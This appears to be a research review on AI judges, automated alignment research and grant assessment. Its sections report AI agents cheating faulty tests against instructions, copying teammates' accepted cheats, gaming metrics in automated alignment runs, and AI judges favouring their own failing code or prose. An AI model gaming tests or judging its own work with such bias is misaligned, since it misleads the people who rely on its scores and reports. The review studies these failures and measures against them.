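Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to mitigate ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. A method succeeded if it improved the score on that failure's benchmark without harming the model's general abilities. The agents chose what to try, but their methods were ranked by test results rather than by an AI judge's opinion of the ideas.

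When many methods are compared on one score, the winner's score exaggerates how good it is, because part of its lead comes from luck or quirks of the test. The methods therefore also had to work on tests that the agents had not used for selection. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the best methods passed these tests and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those in the original experiments.

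One of these extra checks did use an AI judge, through Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model stages hostile conversations with the model under test and another grades the transcripts. Deciding whether a model lied in a particular conversation is a much narrower task than deciding whether a research idea is promising, but a method could still pass by exploiting something the grader overlooks.

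For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the researchers closed 20%. This doesn't show that the agents had better ideas, because eight hours is a short time for research and much of the agents' advantage came from repeated testing. But starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results, so the first idea may not matter much when a pipeline can test many.

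Somebody had already identified all ten failures and found a way to measure them. By contrast, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which the metrics often didn't measure what mattered in the alignment question, and agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly. Each run also produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and researchers who read them often came away with the wrong impression. A team in that position has an obvious reason to ask another model to read the logs, which would bring back the AI judge the metric was supposed to replace.

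### Agents that copy a cheat

A faulty test does more damage when agents can see what passed it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), AI agents solved programming problems with one faulty test each. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to pass it, but 7% of agents cheated this way when they worked alone.

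Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team had a shared file listing every teammate's earlier code and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Selection pressure can therefore act before there is any accepted code to imitate, if the agents know what the judge rewards.

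Seeing a successful cheat had an even larger effect. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to stop agents from copying it. In the simple selection model, losing traits become rarer because entrants copy only winners, but Vaid's agents also learned from losers. Even a judge that caught every cheat might therefore not stop cheating from spreading while the rejected work stayed visible. These were programming tasks with a planted fault, and the rates could be quite different in alignment research, where a cheat might be a method that works only on the benchmark.

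### Selection by judged promise

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions a researcher might ask, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety evaluation had not covered. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

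Researchers who had not taken part in that discussion agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. Every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance.

Even the 60% could come from guessing. If 19 models all guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would typically score about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues found. Fable 5 probably does have some ability, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Most of the other models show little sign of any ability.

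On the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31% when it could see the question and 47% when it couldn't. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. The models were judging how well each proposal answered the question, although their instructions told them not to focus on that. AI reviewers of grant proposals also seem to reward a close fit with the call for proposals.

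### How fair is the comparison with people?

The researchers were not very good at this task at first either. Before the discussions, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. In the online comments on *TASTE*, one commenter objected that the people had discussed their judgements and the models hadn't. One of the researchers behind the benchmark accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another commenter pointed out that the people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

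The gap also depends heavily on four proposals, which appear in 40 of the 92 pairs. Without those pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, narrowing the gap from 17 points to 8.

The way the proposals were selected probably made the task harder for AI judges. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, and graders running on the same model helped select the ones that people saw. This presumably removed most proposals with flaws that a language model could recognise. TASTE therefore tests how well judges choose between proposals that had already been filtered, and the same models might do better at weeding out bad ideas from a larger pool.

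People can also misjudge promise badly. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered the two they considered best out of 40 AI-written proposals in a real selection round for a research fellowship, where the selectors didn't know AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last.

An earlier test, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* (2025), measured papers' promise by how quickly they gained citations rather than by expert opinion. Models predicted citation speed poorly, but citations partly reflect fashion, and the models tested are now old.

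### What a near-chance judge selects

Agents can't learn a pattern from random errors, so the risk in a closed loop comes from a judge that makes consistent errors. At least some of the models in TASTE seem to do this.

Baig and colleagues asked five models separately which proposal in each pair was more important. The last two columns show how strongly those ratings correlated with each model's own choice and with the researchers' choice.

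| Model | Agreed with researchers | Importance and the model's choice | Importance and the researchers' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60% | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| Kimi K3 | 59% | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 0.56 | 0.07 |

Opus 5 was right about as often as random guessing would be, even though its choices followed a pattern. It chose the proposals it considered important, and the researchers mostly disagreed with it about which ones were important. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51 but had little connection with the models' own choices. So the models could partly recognise something the researchers valued, but gave it almost no weight when choosing.

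The researchers could be wrong about importance and Opus 5 right, since nobody carried out the projects to see which turned out to be valuable. But if the researchers are right, a loop in which such a judge selects the projects would favor those that a language model rates as important, whether or not they are.

A judge with low accuracy would select only weakly for quality, leaving little to offset a bias. If scores and quality both follow bell curves, and a judge picks the better of two proposals 77% of the time, the tenth it scores highest would average about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in quality. At 60% accuracy the gain falls to about 0.5, and at 52% to about 0.1. Even these figures overstate the gain, because the pairs in TASTE had clear differences in score and most real choices are closer.

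In the simple selection model, a style bonus of half a standard deviation raised the share of AI-style work from 50% to 94% by the fourth round. The speed of this change depends on the size of the bonus relative to the spread of scores, so it would be the same if the scores had nothing to do with merit. Any consistent preference, such as AI reviewers' preference for a confident tone, could then decide which alignment projects survive.

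That last step is an argument rather than a finding. The same model wrote all the proposals in TASTE, in the same format, so style can't have varied much, and the preference for "important" projects may reflect their content. Researchers could test the effect of style directly by rewriting one proposal in each pair in a more confident tone, leaving the plan unchanged, and counting how many verdicts flip. A better but more expensive test would be to have an AI judge select from one pool of proposals over several rounds while a lottery selects from an identical pool. Researchers could then run the surviving projects from both pools and compare the results.

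Baig and colleagues ran something close to a one-round version when they compared proposals from their full system, including its AI selection, with proposals that Opus 4.6 wrote without the system. Researchers preferred each kind about half the time. But they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the selection helped.

### Could measurement replace judgement?

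The optimistic view is that pipelines will need less judgement over time. If trying an idea takes few enough resources, a pipeline can test twenty ideas instead of picking one, and researchers can build benchmarks for failures that nobody can measure today. AI is also getting better at choosing experiments.

The best evidence for this is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). A model receives a fixed research problem, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them. Its score depends on how much computing it needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Across eight tasks and 24 experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores show no such acceleration.

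This is a strong reason to expect automated selection to work for alignment problems with a good metric. It is much weaker evidence that AI judges can tell which problems are worth solving, because TasteVal supplies the problem. When Baig and colleagues tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both were among the strongest models on general agentic tasks, but they scored near chance on TASTE. In the online discussion, the researcher who replied to commenters expected developers to keep improving models' judgement wherever a clear metric exists, but was unsure how well that would carry over to problems without one.

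Some alignment questions, such as what risks a future system will pose or whether a model is safe overall, have no clear metric even after the research is finished. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research on these questions to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. Human research has such errors too, but the forum version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains that research agents share weights, training and data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

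Suppose a safety case rests on three studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. All three will be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors are independent, but it could be one time in ten if they rely on the same assumption. An AI judge that shares this assumption would approve all three studies even when it is mistaken.

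## Which measures weaken the loop?

Measures against the loop can change the judge, the pool of submissions, the way funders select from that pool, or the results that count as success. Calibrating a judge against human verdicts has the best experimental support, and it could in principle correct even a bias that all models share. But the experiments cover only single rounds of judging, and nobody seems to have studied whether any of these measures keeps working as authors or models adapt to it.

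### Steering the judge

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations while the model runs, which pushes its behaviour in one direction. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested steering against self-preference in a judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's. Three uninvolved models supplied the reference verdicts.

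One vector is the average difference in activations between biased and unbiased choices, and another was found by optimisation. The table gives the results when the judge did not know which summary was its own, alongside those for a version of the judge trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

| Correction | Unjustified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
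|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector mostly makes the judge vote against its own summaries. When the judge knew which summary was its own, that vector reversed 93% of the justified votes as well. If the three kinds of vote in the table were equally common, the optimised vector would spoil as many correct verdicts as it fixed wrong ones (47 + 50 = 97). DPO fixes fewer, but under the same assumption it would fix many more than it spoiled. Warning the judge about self-preference in the prompt fixed none of the unjustified votes.

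These results come from one small model on one task. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, which a funder renting a commercial model usually doesn't have.

### Hiding who wrote the text

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) describes a way to reduce self-preference by editing the text instead of changing the judge. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their reasoning, then judged their own answers against other models'. When another model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, the judges became worse at recognising their own answers and less likely to prefer the incorrect ones. People who checked 500 examples found the original and altered versions equally good.

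Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. This should have removed the remaining clues, but self-preference rose. Once the styles matched, the judges seem to have favoured the answer they agreed with. Chen, Wang and colleagues had reduced self-preference by having an uninvolved model rewrite both answers, so it may matter which model does the rewriting.

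Some of the original bias may also have come from poor judgement on hard questions. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for difficulty to this experiment, Llama 4 Scout still favoured its own answers by 6 to 8 points, while two smaller judges did not favour theirs.

Swapping a couple of words won't remove a judge's general preference for AI prose. A funder could have one model rewrite every proposal in the same plain style before judging, so that applicants gain nothing from polish. This is untested on proposals, and the rewriting might delete a caveat or fill in a gap that a reviewer ought to see. Disclosure statements work against this approach because the label can influence the judge.

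### Calibrating the judge against people

Suppose a judge is on average 80% confident that the longer of two answers is better, but people prefer the longer one only 60% of the time. Lowering the judge's confidence by 20 points in such cases corrects the bias without retraining the model. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) generalises this idea. It defines the bias for a group of comparisons as

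bias = | average of (human verdict − judge's confidence) |

where the human verdict is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. The calculation is separate for each range of confidence, because a judge might be overconfident at 90% and accurate at 60%. The method, called multicalibration, corrects many groups at once. It searches numerical representations of the answers for patterns in the judge's errors, so nobody has to list the biases beforehand.

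Across five data sets, the method cut the median calibration error linked to position by about 64%, to length by 60% and to model family by 46%. The best competing methods reduced these errors by 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Specifying which comparisons differed in length cut the length error by roughly another third.

Calibrating AI judges against human scores could correct a taste that AI models share, because the standard comes from people. With enough plans scored by both people and AI, for example, a funder could remove most of the preference for AI-written plans seen in the physics study. However, *A CaLLM Judge* did not test AI-written text as a group, and the correction would also lower the scores of people who naturally write like AI.

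The main drawback is the human labour required. Calibration left a position error of 2.8% on the largest data set, which had 73,900 comparisons, and 13.4% on the smallest, which had 709. A funder would probably be nearer the small end, since even the largest UK test of AI scoring had only 2,267 applications. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can more than halve the number of human labels needed.

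The funder would also have to collect new verdicts as applicants changed how they wrote. Calibration copies human preferences, including any preference for safe projects.

### Panels of judges from different vendors

A panel dilutes a preference that only one judge has. Write judge j's score for a text as

score = quality + s + f_j + e_j

where s is the taste all the judges share, f_j is judge j's extra liking for its own family's text and e_j is random error. Averaging four judges from different families cuts a family bonus of 6.7 points from one of them to 1.7. It does nothing to s, because every judge adds the same amount.

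A panel of judges could have done little to reduce the bias in the Laurito study. In Żatuchin's rebuilt data, even the judge that chose GPT-4's product descriptions least often chose them 77% of the time, far more often than people did, so no average of the five judges could fall below 77%. AI judges may also share a preference for formatted answers. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges chose answers with headings and lists 17 to 40 percentage points more often than two human readers did, though the comparison used only 30 pairs.

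A panel can even strengthen the selection pressure from a taste its judges share. In the simple selection model with a noisy judge, averaging four such judges halves the random error if their errors are independent. The winners' average quality then rises from about 62 to 65, but the AI-style share of first-round wins also rises, from 65% to 69%, because the bonus for AI style is now larger relative to the random error.

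Real judges' errors are far from independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with trusted labels. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n with average correlation ρ is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

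which comes to 1.4 for these three. Mixing vendors made little difference. Among the six leading models in the study, errors correlated at 0.42 between vendors and at 0.40 among three Gemini models.

Kohli found much the same with nine judges from seven model families. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second data set, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use the correct answers.

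Panels of three different models cut average bias in sentiment and toxicity ratings by 35% to 37% in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026). They worked better when the prompts and rating scales could also differ. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of models from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

A funder could get more independent votes by mixing strong models with weaker ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority verdict was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone (91.5% against 93.3%), although it did better on a set of safety questions. All these tests measured shared mistakes on questions with trusted labels, and only the Laurito data bear directly on a shared preference for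 AI prose.

### Keeping the pool of ideas varied

Correcting the judge won't help much if the applicants all propose similar projects. One way to avoid this is for AI assistants to ask questions instead of rewriting ideas. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a system called DivAlign that coordinates the suggestions different researchers receive.

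It first builds a profile of each researcher from a biography and up to 15 papers, listing past directions, tools built and problems left open. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then suggests five projects per researcher. The same model scores each project from 0 to 1 for fit, meaning whether the researcher could carry it out, understand the literature and learn something new. Finally, the system assigns one project to each person, choosing at every step the remaining match with the highest value of

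fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest project already assigned

A project with a fit of 0.78 and a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.64. One with a fit of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.50 scores 0.66, so it wins despite fitting slightly less well.

Xu, Wang and colleagues tried this on the profiles of 95 AI researchers in five subfields. When each researcher got one suggestion from a simple prompt, the average similarity between a project and its nearest neighbour was 0.704. It fell to 0.663 when each got the best-fitting of five suggestions, and to 0.608 with DivAlign. Average fit was almost the same with DivAlign (0.773) as with the best-fitting suggestions (0.774). Sixteen researchers compared sets of five projects without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred DivAlign's sets more often than the simple prompt's, for both quality and variety.

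Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the same suggestions and agreed with Haiku on the best one for only 29 of the 95 researchers, compared with about 19 expected by chance. This makes the fit result less reassuring, because keeping 99.9% of the score is easy if the score barely identifies the best project. Using a stronger model didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet made the suggestions and each researcher got the best-fitting one, the projects were more alike than Haiku's.

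DivAlign also needs a coordinator who can see everyone's ideas, which competing applicants would be unlikely to accept. A funder could apply the same penalty when choosing among finished proposals. But then a good proposal could lose because the funder had already chosen a similar one, and funders sometimes want two teams on the same problem.

### UKRI's eight measures

On September 10, 2026, UKRI announced eight changes to grant assessment, to begin in October. It is making them in response to rising demand as well as AI, and they support a target of halving processing times by 2031.

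| Measure | Bearing on AI-written applications |
|---|---|
| Limits on applications where UKRI expects high demand | Reduces their number |
| Larger, longer awards for government priorities | Fewer competitions to enter, with more at stake in each |
| Freedom for programme directors to choose assessment methods | Depends on the method |
| Interviews or other in-person checks for higher-risk awards | Applicants must explain the project themselves |
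| More distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another | Reviewers increase along with applications |
| A trial of first sifting by UKRI staff | People make the cut that CRANE gave to AI |
| A trial of weighted criteria | Could give originality more weight |
| A trial of AI-assisted assessment on past applications | Could lead to AI judging |

Interviews are the measure most directly relevant to AI writing, and the AI trial is the most directly relevant to AI judging. Most of the other measures are meant to manage workload. UKRI's *Improving the funding service* cautions that no single measure will suit every funding call.

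Distributed review solves the shortage of reviewers by having applicants review each other's applications, but it could also introduce AI judging that the funder never chose. Under the UK government's *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, anyone who applies agrees to review up to five other applications. Applicants who used AI to write their own applications may also use it to review.

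Weighted criteria may change less than their designers hope. The Innovation and Research Caucus's *Rebuilding the Assessment System* describes an audit of 34,869 assessments at Innovate UK, the UKRI body that funds business innovation. The ten criteria worked as a single overall judgement, although weighting them equally affected which projects won. A separate score for originality is useful only if reviewers judge originality separately.

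### Limits, interviews, track record and lotteries

Limits on applications reduce the number submitted but do not change the judge's preferences, and they weaken selection pressure only slightly. In the model with the noisy judge, halving the number of applications for the same number of awards lowers the AI-style share of first-round wins from 65% to 62%.

*The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) explains that funders rarely limit how many opportunities a person may apply for, and more often restrict resubmissions or the number of bids from each institution. Institutional limits move the first round of selection into universities, which may have less experience of it. If a university uses an AI judge to pick its bids, the same preferences could affect selection twice, first at the university and then at the funder.

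In a *Nature* article, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon propose moving away from written grant proposals altogether, according to Academica's *Adapting research grant applications to reduce applicant agentic AI use*. They would instead rely on interviews, the team's research performance and portfolio assessment.

An interview can reveal whether applicants understand and can defend a plan that a model wrote for them. However, interviews take a lot of panel time and may reward confident speakers. If the funder draws up the shortlist from written proposals, the judge's preference for AI prose has already affected who gets an interview.

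A track record is harder to generate quickly with AI than a proposal is, but judging applicants by it favours established researchers over newcomers with better ideas. It is also linked to the loop, because NIH projects with more AI text in their proposals went on to produce slightly more papers. A funder that counted papers would therefore reward those applicants again.

A lottery makes small differences in score irrelevant among proposals above a threshold. If the funder in the noisy-judge model draws winners at random from the top 30% of proposals instead of taking the top 10%, the AI-style share of wins falls from 65% to 60%, but the winners' average quality also falls, from about 62 to 58. With a perfectly accurate judge of quality, average quality would fall by closer to 6 points, so lotteries make most sense where scores are unreliable. The style bonus still helps proposals reach the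 threshold, and only a lottery among all applicants would remove that advantage.

### Judging by results

A judge's preferences matter less when an external check can overrule them, such as running a program's tests or having another laboratory try to reproduce a finding. This worked for Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, whose methods had to improve a measured score. Xu, Wang and colleagues cite studies suggesting that promising AI-generated research ideas can become weaker once someone carries them out, which a judge reading only the proposal would miss.

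A check on code has to run the tests rather than ask a judge to predict the results. Pombal and colleagues asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, yet it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code by unrelated models. Running the tests avoids this bias, although Vaid's experiments showed that agents can cheat a faulty test.

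The results of a grant come years after the funding decision. Citations are also slow to accumulate, and they partly follow fashion. A replication can establish that a finding is true but provides little evidence that it was worth finding. Much work in theory and the humanities has nothing comparable to test. If funders paid only for what they could check soon, researchers would tailor their writing to those checks, and long or exploratory projects would suffer.

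Project results can still improve a judge if funders use them to check its past scores. UKRI's trial will compare what AI would have concluded with the decisions UKRI actually made, so a good match would show that AI reproduces the panels' choices, including their mistakes. Later results would be a better standard, but most rejected projects have none. A lottery helps because it funds some lower-scoring proposals that a panel would have rejected, which lets the funder check whether higher-scoring projects did better.

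### The measures compared

| Measure | Step it acts on | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Judge | Fixed up to 97% of unjustified self-preference in one small model | Overturns many correct verdicts |
| Hiding authorship | Judge | Two synonyms reduced self-preference; paraphrasing by the judge raised it | Leaves shared tastes and beliefs |
| Calibration to human verdicts | Judge | Cut position, length and family errors by 46% to 64% | Many human verdicts, renewed as writing changes |
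| Mixed-vendor panel | Judge | Dilutes family effects; nine judges were worth about two | Leaves the shared taste |
| DivAlign | Pool | Nearest-neighbour similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.61 | Needs a central coordinator |
| Limits on applications | Selection | No test of their effect on AI writing | Moves selection to institutions |
| Interviews | Selection | No test against AI-written proposals | Panel time |
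| Track record | Selection | No test against AI-written proposals | Favours established researchers |
| Lottery above a threshold | Selection | Calculation only: slows the spread of a style | Funds weaker proposals on average |
| Checkable results | Outcome | Worked for alignment problems with a good test | Late, and covers only part of what matters |
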